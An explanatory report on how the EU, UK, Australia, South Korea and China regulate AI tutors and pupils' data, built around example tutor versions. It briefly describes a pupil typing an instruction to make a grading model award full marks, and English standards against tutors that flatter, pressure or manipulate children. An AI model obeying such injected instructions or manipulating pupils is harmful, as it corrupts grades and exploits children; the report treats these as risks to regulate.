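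Separately from the proposed EU KIDS Act, the Commission could add a new use to Annex III. Under Article 7, it would have to show that the use poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. Colonna criticises this procedure as reactive, because the Commission may be unable to add a use until pupils have come to harm or serious concerns have emerged.

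## What must suppliers and schools do under the AI Act, and by when?

Version B of the example tutor, whose end-of-unit report informs grades, is high-risk. From 2 December 2027, its maker must test and document it before selling it in the EU, and the school must supervise its use and tell pupils about it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026. Version A, which only gives practice feedback, comes with lighter duties that already apply.

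### Building and testing version B

The company must run a risk management process for as long as version B is in use. It has to identify the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and consider how the system affects children. One risk is that the report underrates pupils who can add fractions but are still learning the language of the questions. The company could simplify the wording of the questions, or have the report warn the teacher when a result depends on only a few answers.

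The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A small company cannot inspect all the data behind the language model it buys, but it can choose which pupils it tests the report on. If it tests only pupils from selective schools in one city, it will learn little about how the system assesses other children. To check whether the system marks down pupils with epilepsy, the company would need health data. The amended Act allows it to use such data only if the check is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

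Before selling version B, the company must write technical documentation covering the system's design, data and tests. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce. The company must also give the school separate instructions that explain what the report is for, how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail.

The system must also log events automatically. For version B, useful logs would record which answers went into a report and which version of the language model processed them. Without these logs, neither the company nor the school could work out why a pupil got 54 out of 100.

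The human oversight rule affects how the system is designed as well as how teachers use it. A teacher must be able to understand the report's limits and disregard or override it, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to trust automated output too much. A screen that shows only a mark and an "accept" button encourages that tendency, while adding the child's answers lets the teacher check the mark.

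The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, so the company has to decide how often a report may be wrong and justify its choice. The company must also protect the system from manipulation. In version B, for example, a pupil could type an instruction telling the language model to award full marks.

### Self-assessment and the CE mark

The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets all these requirements. It can do this itself because, among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the EU's amending regulation. The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A school should therefore read the CE mark on version B as the company's own statement that it complies, since no independent body has to test the report.

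The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correcting faults. It must keep monitoring version B after the sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to do this monitoring, three months before the duties begin.

Much of the necessary information belongs to the company that supplies the language model. The Act requires this supplier and the tutoring company to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the tutoring company needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The fines should strengthen a small company's position when a much larger supplier offers only standard terms, though nobody has tested this yet.

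### The school's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the school must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A head teacher who tells staff to accept every mark the software gives has not given them authority. The school is also responsible for the data it controls. For example, if a pupil did half the unit on paper while ill, the school should not let the software count the missing exercises as failures.

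The school must monitor how version B performs. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the school must stop using the system and inform the company and the regulator. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Consistently marking down disabled pupils in the system's reports could therefore count as a serious incident, even if nobody was physically hurt.

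Schools must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law or another rule provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months is too short if a report from October counts towards a grade that a family disputes in June.

The school must tell pupils that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A state school that counts as a public authority must also register its use of version B, and may not use the system if the company has not registered it. If the school also uses the system on teachers, for example by judging them on their classes' reports, it must notify them and their representatives.

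### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before using version B for the first time, the school must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the assessment to cover:

- how the school will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harm it could do them
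- how staff will oversee it
- what the school will do if the harm occurs, including how families can complain

The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Recital 96 lists education among these services, so most private schools are probably included. The recital also suggests consulting representatives of the people affected, which for a school could mean parents and older pupils.

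Part of this work overlaps with the GDPR's impact assessment, and the school may refer to that document instead of repeating it. The school may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the supplier. This should save time, but a reused assessment could miss something specific to the school, such as a large group of pupils who have recently arrived from abroad.

The school sends the results to the regulator on a template that the EU's AI Office must develop. A public authority must also include a summary in its EU database entry, where parents can read it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before using it.

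### The pupil's right to an explanation

A pupil can ask the school to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the pupil considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must then give a "clear and meaningful" account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For version B, the school might say that the software reported weak results on six of ten fraction exercises, and that the teacher gave those results less weight than a written test.

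Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, Article 86 can cover decisions that are not fully automated, but it is similarly unclear whether a single unit grade matters enough to qualify. Article 86 also gives no right to have the grade changed. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must at least let people challenge the decision effectively.

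It is unclear whether pupils can already use this right. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But those sections contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A school could argue that no tutor is legally high-risk before December 2027, so there is nothing to explain yet. This argument seems likely to succeed, even though it would mean that nobody can use a right that is already in force.

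### When a school becomes a provider

A school that uses version B as supplied remains a deployer. Under Article 25, a school or company takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If only the name has changed, a contract can leave those duties with the original provider.

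The easiest way for a school to become a provider by accident is to change a system's purpose. A school that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to mark essays and propose grades has turned it into a system for evaluating pupils. The school would then need to do the risk management, testing and documentation described above, which few schools could do. A school might face the same problem if it adopted a policy of grading pupils from version A's estimates of mastery, against the vendor's instructions.

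An individual teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks for a mark is a harder case. She is using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose, but the Act does not specify how much a user must do to "modify" a system's purpose.

The chatbot's original provider must normally give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known faults. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A school that ignores such a term could have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to meet them.

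### What already applies to version A

The duty to make sure users know they are dealing with AI also covers version A. Its provider should not rely on the exception for obvious cases, because an 11-year-old may miss what is obvious to an adult, especially if the tutor has a human name and says it is proud of her. A plain notice at the start of the first session would be safer.

The provider must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. For products already on the market before 2 August 2026, this duty began on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extra four months did not apply to the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

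Under the amended Article 4, both the company and the school must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use the tutor, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until July 2026, the Act required them to ensure a "sufficient level" as far as they could. The European Union cited the burden on smaller organisations as the reason for the change. A short course on how version A estimates mastery, and how it goes wrong, would probably be enough. The duty does not cover teaching pupils about AI, because they do not use the tutor on the school's behalf.

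### The timetable and older systems

| Date | What applies to AI tutors |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring pupils' emotions, and the original AI literacy rule |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell users they are dealing with AI, and to mark text from new products |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark text from products already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Provider and school duties for high-risk education systems |
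| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the product as a whole, so if the company lawfully supplies version B to one school in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which should include those sold to state schools, but has no end date for products intended only for private schools.

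This gives companies a reason to launch early. The advantage may not last long for an AI tutor, because developers regularly replace their language models. Moving version B to a new model that marks answers differently looks like a significant design change, but the amending regulation does not specify whether it counts as one. A school buying a tutor in 2028 should ask the company whether it claims the exemption.

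### Missing technical standards

The Act sets goals, such as appropriate accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. It may comply in other ways, but then has to show that its own method is good enough.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated by its research service). The makers of version B can therefore consult a standard on organising their company, but not yet one on testing the accuracy of their report.

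### Supervisors and fines

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most AI tutors, and anyone, including a parent, may complain to them. EU countries had to appoint these authorities by August 2025. About a year later, only a few, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their official contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

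The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises a system when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It would therefore supervise a tutor that OpenAI built on its own model. Version B's maker buys its model from another company, so the maker answers to a national authority, as does the school.

The maximum fine for breaking most provider and deployer duties, including the transparency rules, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For banned practices, such as inferring boredom from webcam images as version C does, it is €35 million or 7%. Large companies face whichever amount is higher and smaller ones whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000 in fines for version B and €140,000 for version C.

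Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a state school might face no fine. The Act also leaves the fundamental rights impact assessment off its list of duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million. Unless national law adds a penalty, a school that skips the assessment may risk little more than an order to do it.

### Was the delay justified?

The delay began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). In the final text, the European Union's stated reasons are that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. The Commission had wanted the power to start the duties earlier if standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date, which is easier to plan for but will apply even if the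 standards are not ready.

Civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package of changes as a rollback of digital rights. Their objection has some merit in schools, because a child who was 11 in August 2026 will be 15 before every older system in state schools has to comply. By then, she will already have many of the grades that decide her next school.

The official reasons for the delay are convincing for the technical requirements, since a small company would otherwise have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. They are weaker for schools, which don't need a technical standard to tell pupils that software helps to grade them or to give a trained teacher the authority to overrule it. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties and delayed only the rest.

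## How do the United Kingdom and Australia regulate AI products for schools?

The United Kingdom and Australia both rely on privacy law and on official standards for what a safe AI product for schools should do. Neither has a law like the EU AI Act that sorts school software by risk. In England, the government publishes the standards and leaves suppliers and schools to check products against them. Australia's school systems share a service that assesses products, and the state of Victoria bans its schools from using those that fail.

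### Where the UK Children's Code stops

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so a British school is normally the controller of pupils' data and the tutoring company its processor. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also issued the Children's Code under a 2018 statute. The code adds 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, such as high privacy settings by default. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, though breaking it is not an offence in itself.

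The code binds some of the companies that supply schools, but not schools themselves. According to the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, the code covers any product that children can sign up for directly, even if a nonprofit runs it. It also covers a product supplied through a school if the company uses pupils' data for its own purposes, such as marketing or product development. The code does not apply if the company supplies the product only through schools, uses the data only for the schools' educational functions and acts solely on the schools' instructions. The ICO regards such a product as a digital extension of the school's offline work.

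Version A of the example tutor, which only gives practice feedback, therefore falls outside the code, while Version D falls inside it because the vendor trains its own models on the chats. Oddly, a child has the code's protection when she practises fractions on a free app at home but may lose it at school, where she cannot choose a different product. The ICO assumes that the school, as controller, will protect her, but the Danish and Austrian cases showed how hard it can be for a school to do so when the supplier is large.

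The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added part of the code's approach to the UK GDPR. Controllers that offer online services likely to be used by children must now consider "children's higher protection matters" when they design their data processing: how best to protect and support children who use the service, and that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs at different ages. The duty covers the same category of online services as the code and applies to controllers, so it probably leaves out version A's supplier too.

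Another part of the Act reduces pupils' protection. UK law used to allow significant decisions based solely on automated processing in only a few situations, as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR still does. The Act allows them on most legal bases if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, but not for children specifically. An English school therefore has more freedom than a French one to let software place pupils in maths sets and to review a placement only when a parent complains.

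### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, sets out 13 product safety standards for companies that sell generative AI to schools and colleges. It applies only to England, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems. Some standards depend on the company that makes the language model, but the department says the company dealing with the school is responsible for checking that the product meets them.

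The January update added four standards, on thinking skills, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The other nine cover more familiar ground:

| Standard | What the department expects | Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A clear statement of what the product is for and whom it suits, with evidence for any claims | "Fractions practice for ages 10 to 12" is enough, but a promise of better test results needs evidence |
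| Educational use cases | A choice from a list of uses | Personalised learning, assessment and digital assistant |
| Filtering | Harmful content blocked throughout a conversation, including in other languages and misspelt words | The filter must still work in the fortieth message, and when the pupil logs in on her own phone |
| Monitoring and reporting | Logs of prompts and replies, and alerts to staff about harmful content or signs that a child is at risk | The company must confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, who handles child protection, before switching the tutor on |
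| Security | Protection against attempts to bypass the safeguards, and tests of each new version | A new language model needs safety tests before pupils use it |
| Privacy | A privacy notice that children can understand, repeated at intervals, and an impact assessment kept up throughout the product's life | One notice in the parents' welcome pack is not enough |
| Intellectual property | No use of pupils' work for training or product development without permission from the copyright owner or, for under-18s, a parent | The school cannot give this permission for the pupil |
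| Design and testing | Tests with a diverse and realistic range of users, including children | The testers should include pupils with dyslexia and pupils still learning English |
| Governance | A risk assessment, a formal complaints process and available policies on safety decisions | A parent can report a harmful reply and expect a quick answer |

Under the privacy standard, companies that process personal data should also comply with the Children's Code. The standard therefore covers some of what the code does not, but only as guidance.

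### Thinking skills

The standard on cognitive development is meant to stop pupils from relying on the software to think for them. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask for a first step, offer increasingly detailed hints, and show the full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". If a pupil asks version A for 1/4 + 2/4, the tutor might first ask what the 4 stands for. The product should also record when pupils try to make it do the work, for example by pasting in text or clicking to reveal an answer, and report this to teachers. The company should publish a plan for monitoring the product's effects on children's development.

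Software cannot easily tell whether an attempt is genuine. A pupil who has learned that any number unlocks the solution can enter one without trying the problem. Pasted text may come from a chatbot, or from a dictation program used by a pupil who finds typing difficult. The rule on worked examples is also debatable, because psychologists have often found that beginners learn more from studying worked examples than from struggling with problems unaided. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material, so a company with good evidence for starting a new topic with a worked example would have to argue for an exception.

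### Emotional dependence and distress

Products should not imply that they have feelings or a personality. The department wants them to avoid statements beginning with "I" and names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-play tasks such as language practice. Version A would fail if it had a human name and told an 11-year-old it was proud of her. A name alone is harder to judge. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* checks the company's own spoken maths tutor, Skye, against the 13 standards, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "Skye" suggests a person.

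The AI tutor should not ask pupils about personal matters or try to prolong a session. It should have time limits, including a hard limit that only a teacher or administrator can reset. A pupil who reaches the hard limit while revising at home in the evening may have to wait until morning.

The mental health standard followed "high profile cases" that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, said in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. Under the standard, products should look for signs of distress, including mentions of suicide, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden increases in use at night. They should direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the safeguarding lead.

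Version A would need such a system even though it teaches only fractions, because pupils can type anything into it. The system will make mistakes. It may send an alert when a child writes "this is killing me", though the child is probably complaining about the homework. A school that receives 30 such alerts a week may stop reading them carefully. To protect children from dependence, the standards also call for a report on every pupil's level of engagement, which means monitoring all pupils more closely. The department tries to limit the intrusion by asking companies to store as little data as possible and to tell teachers the nature of personal exchanges without revealing their content.

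### Manipulation

The last standard covers products for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, threats and social pressure, such as telling a child that her classmates have already finished. Version A may award a badge for completing a unit, because the department accepts small, transparent rewards with an educational purpose, but it must not mix advertisements into a lesson or use biased wording to steer families towards a paid version. The English standard covers much milder behaviour than the EU AI Act, which bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

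### What force the standards have

The standards are guidance. The department does not test or license products or list those that pass, and failing a standard carries no penalty in itself. However, a company that fails one may also be breaking the law. The privacy standard, for example, overlaps with the UK GDPR, under which the ICO can audit and fine companies. The Online Safety Act covers AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites, so it would probably not apply to version A, which does neither.

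Suppliers have been quick to declare that they comply. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), whose product is for teachers, published a table of how it met each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards, which gave it a head start. The table is still the company's own account of its product, however. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the additions, many of which reflected what students had asked for, but doubted that many tools already in schools would meet them. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the department are now collecting practical examples to show what the standards mean.

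The government also relies on the standards when people ask for firmer rules. In April 2026 the department was asked in a parliamentary question whether it ensured that schools and parents consented to AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace before young pupils could use them. In reply, the minister stressed that schools should weigh the benefits and risks, and pointed to the standards (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026).

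The department's standards may matter most in the government's own tutoring plan. In January 2026 the government announced that it would develop AI tutoring tools with teachers and make them available to schools by the end of 2027. It estimated that the tools could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils aged 13 to 16 each year. The department cannot fine an ordinary supplier for ignoring its standards, but as a buyer it can make them a condition of the contract and test the tools before paying for them.

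The plan will also show whether the standards suit these pupils. Ministers want to offer them something closer to the private tuition that richer families buy. A human tutor explains a full solution when a pupil is stuck, learns what worries her and stays until she understands. The standards restrict all three in software. There are good reasons for each restriction, but they will affect a pupil with nobody at home to ask more than one whose parents can help after the session ends.

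### Australia's framework and shared assessment

Most Australian states at first banned generative AI in their public schools. In October 2023 the country's education ministers unanimously approved the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools, according to Education Services Australia, a company the ministers own. Its six principles cover teaching, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and safety. Education Matters' *Harnessing positive change through AI* reports that the framework led schools to lift their bans from the first term of 2024.

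Head teachers need more than principles such as fairness to decide whether to buy a particular product, so the ministers gave Education Services Australia A$1 million to set expectations for AI products. The organisation built these into an existing scheme, Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), which began in 2019 and serves government, Catholic and independent schools across Australia, as well as schools in New Zealand.

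A supplier can begin with a short readiness survey and then ask the scheme's working group of privacy and security experts from the school systems to give its product priority. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Choosing safer technologies for schools and kura*, the supplier answers detailed questions about the product, and assessors review the answers and give a risk rating. The ministry stresses that a rating is not an endorsement.

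The scheme requires suppliers of AI products to keep users' data out of model training by default (Safer Technologies 4 Schools, 2025). Suppliers must also test whether users can bypass the safeguards, and appoint an AI ethics lead who handles complaints and is independent of the development team. A small company might struggle to fill this role if most of its staff are on the development team.

Some products cannot get an assessment. In April 2025, Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Excluded / High Risk List* excluded general chatbots not designed for education, AI that predicts emotions or learning difficulties, and automated decisions about matters such as enrolment and discipline. It also excluded every use that the EU AI Act prohibits. Version C, which infers boredom from webcam images, would be excluded for more than one reason. Version A could qualify because the list makes an exception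 for adaptive learning profiles used only to benefit the pupil or school. The company would have to remove identifying details before sending anything to the language model.

This list conflicts with the English standards on one point. It excluded services that analyse pupils' emotions or process mental health data, while England now expects an AI tutor to detect distress. A company selling version A in both countries might have to switch off distress detection in Australia or negotiate an exception. The scheme has since added a separate Responsible AI standard, so a supplier should check the current rules before building two versions.

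### The Children's Online Privacy Code

In December 2024 the Australian Parliament ordered the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, to write a binding privacy code for children's online services. At the start of December 2026, the OAIC's *Children’s Online Privacy Code* still listed the final text as due by 10 December. The draft that the OAIC published for consultation in March 2026, *Privacy (Children’s Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), leaves the start date blank. Either house of Parliament can still strike down the final code after it is registered.

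The draft covers school software. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, which would include an AI tutor, and to services "primarily concerned with the activities of children". The OAIC gives school management systems that monitor students' performance as an example of the latter, so the draft could also cover a dashboard that only teachers open. Unlike the UK's code, the draft has no exemption for a company that acts solely on a school's instructions.

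The code applies only to organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, which exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. The start-up behind version A might therefore be exempt, while a larger competitor with the same product would have to follow the code. State schools mostly fall under state privacy laws instead of the Act.

By default, a company could collect and use only the data "strictly necessary" to provide the service. The OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) explains that this excludes using data for marketing or to improve the service. Version A could use a child's answers to choose her next exercise, but the company would need consent to use them to develop a better tutor, and that use would also have to be in her best interests.

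Children could consent for themselves from the age of 15. For younger children, a parent or guardian would have to consent, for no more than 12 months at a time. Unlike American school authorisation, the draft does not let a school consent in the parent's place. The draft is less clear about when a company would need consent. Read literally, section 13 requires it before a company collects any personal information about a child under 15. But the section is in the part of the code about how to obtain consent, which suggests that it applies only where privacy law already requires consent. On the literal reading, a school could not give version A to a class of 11-year-olds until every parent had agreed, and would have to ask again the next year. The OAIC could prevent this by stating in the final code that strictly necessary processing for a school does not need consent.

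### What happens when a product fails

England does not require independent testing of AI tutors. If version A gives full answers on request, it fails a standard, but the school may keep using it. The school would still be accountable for any breach of data protection law, and it must have regard to national safeguarding guidance, which calls for suitable filtering and monitoring. The school could more easily justify ignoring the standard on worked examples than the one on alerts about children at risk.

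Australia's scheme adds an outside check, though the assessors start from the supplier's own answers. Only products rated low risk, medium risk or "use responsibly" are eligible for the ST4S badge, according to Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Product Badge Program*. Each school system decides what other consequences a poor rating has, and Victoria's rules are strict. The Victorian Department of Education's *Software and Administration Systems* forbids government schools to use products outside the department's approved panel that the scheme has rated high risk or non-compliant. A school already using one must stop as soon as practicable and within 12 months.

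Victoria also bans products whose makers are "non-participating", meaning that they will not answer the assessors' questions. The Austrian education ministry faced a similar problem when it could not find out what Microsoft did with pupils' data. In Victoria, a supplier that refuses to answer can lose every government school in the state, whereas one that ignores an English school's questions risks losing only that school.

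The Australian assessment is narrower, however. It concentrates on privacy, security and online safety, and a product can get a low risk rating without anyone checking whether pupils learn from it. England asks for more, including evidence of effects on children's development, but does not verify the answers.

Ratings can also go out of date. According to Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *How long is an assessment valid for*, they last two years unless the product changes significantly, and the supplier is responsible for reporting such changes. An AI tutor may change its language model several times in that period. Parents may find it hard to check for themselves because suppliers may not share the full report. Zenva, a company that teaches coding, tells schools to request its report from their own school system in its help page *Safer Technology for Schools (ST4S) Assessment*.

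## How do South Korea, China, India and Brazil regulate AI and pupils' data?

South Korea gave AI software the status of an official textbook and withdrew that status about five months after pupils started using the software. China limits what pupils may do with generative AI at each stage of school. India and Brazil mainly regulate children's data and online services, whether or not the software uses AI. In each country, a school needs to know who must consent to the use of a child's data, whether AI needs approval before it reaches a classroom, and who enforces the rules.

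### South Korea's AI textbooks

In January 2023 South Korea's Ministry of Education announced that schools would start using "AI digital textbooks" in 2025. Publishers would build the software, which would use each pupil's learning data to adapt the material. In effect, the ministry was treating AI tutors as textbooks, so it could require schools to adopt them and they could be paid for with public money.

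The state auditor later found that the ministry had decided this in seven internal meetings, without a pilot and without asking pupils, parents or teachers (Asia Business Daily, *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*). In August 2023 the ministry invited publishers to submit products, and in October it told them that every school would have to adopt the software. It did not give them key technical standards until December, so they had to redesign their systems.

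The ministry scaled back the plan before it started, dropping the versions for Korean and home economics and delaying those for science and social studies until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology. In December 2024 the National Assembly voted to reclassify the software as "educational materials", which schools don't have to adopt, as Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed* reported. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, but the ministry conceded to the opposition and let each school decide whether to use the software in the coming year.

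Lessons began in March 2025 in English, maths and computing. The adoption rate in the first half of the year was in the 30% range, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*. In schools that had chosen the software, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in between March and the end of May, and 8.1% used it on more than ten days. In first-year high school English, 72.8% never logged in.

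The auditor also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at these schools and found that 85.5% had never used the software or had stopped. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that it was a digital copy of the paper book with no significant benefit. These figures cover the first months of a hurried launch, when politicians were arguing over whether the product would survive. They are good evidence that the ministry should have run a pilot, but they don't show much about whether adaptive software can help pupils learn.

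The auditor also criticised the budget. Subscription fees were estimated to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion won (more than $700 million) in 2028. The ministry expected regional education offices to pay these fees from their general grants but had not consulted them first.

On 4 August 2025, after a change of government, South Korea's National Assembly passed a law on textbooks. It limits them to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", according to The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Head teachers may still choose the software, but they lost government funding for it. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported that adoption was expected to fall to 2–3% the next term.

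The law excludes a whole type of software regardless of quality, so good AI tutors lost their textbook status along with bad ones. Australia assesses each product separately. The publishers had invested heavily to meet the ministry's plan, and several have since cut developers' jobs, according to *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026). Two education companies, Visang and i-Scream Media, cut research spending by 37% and 66% respectively in the first three quarters of 2026, even though their sales and operating profits grew. A bill to support the industry has stalled.

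### Korean pupils' data

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires a parent or guardian to consent for a child under 14 when an organisation relies on consent to process personal data. The country's AI textbook project had trouble complying with this and other parts of the law. In May 2025 the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published the results of an inspection focused on KERIS, the state agency overseeing the project. The regulator found two violations of the law and several other potential problems, according to MLex's *South Korea AI textbook project needs better privacy protection, regulator says* (2025).

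The regulator found shortcomings in the legal basis for using the data, transparency, security and pupils' rights. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued preliminary findings and recommendations* (2025), it advised KERIS to rewrite its consent forms and privacy policy, explain why it was collecting pupils' data nationally, and obtain a security certificate. The regulator also advised the ministry to bring its criteria for evaluating the textbooks into line with data protection law. It issued these findings and recommendations more than two months after pupils had started using the software. The ministry could have corrected the forms before any parent signed one if it had asked the regulator to inspect a pilot.

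In May 2026 the regulator and the ministry announced on-site inspections of companies that supply platforms to public education (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Commission announced inspection into educational technology businesses*, 2026). In October the regulator fined the education company Daekyo 3.255 billion won (about $2.2 million) after hackers took the names, birth dates and phone numbers of about 650,000 members of its online learning service.

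The hackers got in through an affiliated company's website, which had an unnecessary connection to Daekyo's member database. A security contractor warned Daekyo of suspicious activity during the first theft, in August 2024. According to 장 (2026), in *'65만명 개인정보 유출' 대교, 과징금 32.5억*, Daekyo did not investigate properly, and the hackers used the same method again six months later. The fine comes to about 5,000 won per person affected.

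South Korea has treated public bodies more leniently than companies. 이데일리's *기업에는 징벌적 수준 과징금 부과…교육청 개인정보 유출 과징금은 ‘0건’* (2026) reports that schools and education offices leaked more than 3.1 million records in three years without being fined, while universities and colleges paid about 1.4 billion won in fines. There is a case for leniency because fining a school takes money from its pupils, but a parent whose child's record leaks from a school has as much to lose as one whose child used Daekyo.

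### The AI Basic Act and school assessment

South Korea's general AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed areas that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. These areas include student assessment from early childhood to secondary education, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

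Version B of the example tutor, whose end-of-unit report informs grades, is probably high-impact. The status of Version A, which only gives practice feedback, is less certain. Its exercises may not significantly affect anyone's fundamental rights, but the definition, unlike the European Commission's draft guidelines, does not distinguish formative from summative evaluation.

No authority has to approve the software first. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the company must determine for itself whether its system is high-impact, and may ask the science minister to confirm. If it is, the company must tell users in advance that the product uses high-impact AI and take safety measures, including human oversight. It must also try to assess the effects on people's rights. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed in this way, which could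 matter more to a company selling to state schools than the duty itself. The rules on notifying users and labelling output also apply to generative AI, so version A must follow them even if it is not high-impact.

Unlike the EU AI Act, the Korean law has no list of banned uses. It does not prohibit Version C, which infers boredom from a child's face and is illegal in French schools, but Korean privacy law still applies to the images.

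The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a hundredth of what Daekyo paid. The Ministry of Science and ICT also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. It rejected calls to suspend the duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). For now, the privacy regulator poses a much greater risk to a Korean tutoring company than the AI law does.

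### China's limits by school stage

China's rules for classrooms depend on the pupil's stage of school. Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), which a ministry committee wrote, sets out three:

- **Primary school:** pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it as a classroom aid.
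- **Middle school (grades 7 to 9):** pupils may, to a moderate extent, analyse the logic of what AI generates.
- **High school (grades 10 to 12):** pupils may explore AI more freely, including how the technology works.

An 11-year-old in China is normally still at primary school. She could use a version of the maths tutor that picks exercises and shows hints an author wrote in advance. If version A answers whatever she types, it seems to count as open-ended generation, so she could use it only with a teacher. Norway and New York have also moved to restrict younger pupils' use of generative AI.

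Under the guide, local education departments should also keep a "whitelist" of the generative AI tools that schools may use, and update it over time. The guide does not set criteria for the list, so one province could approve an AI tutor that another leaves out.

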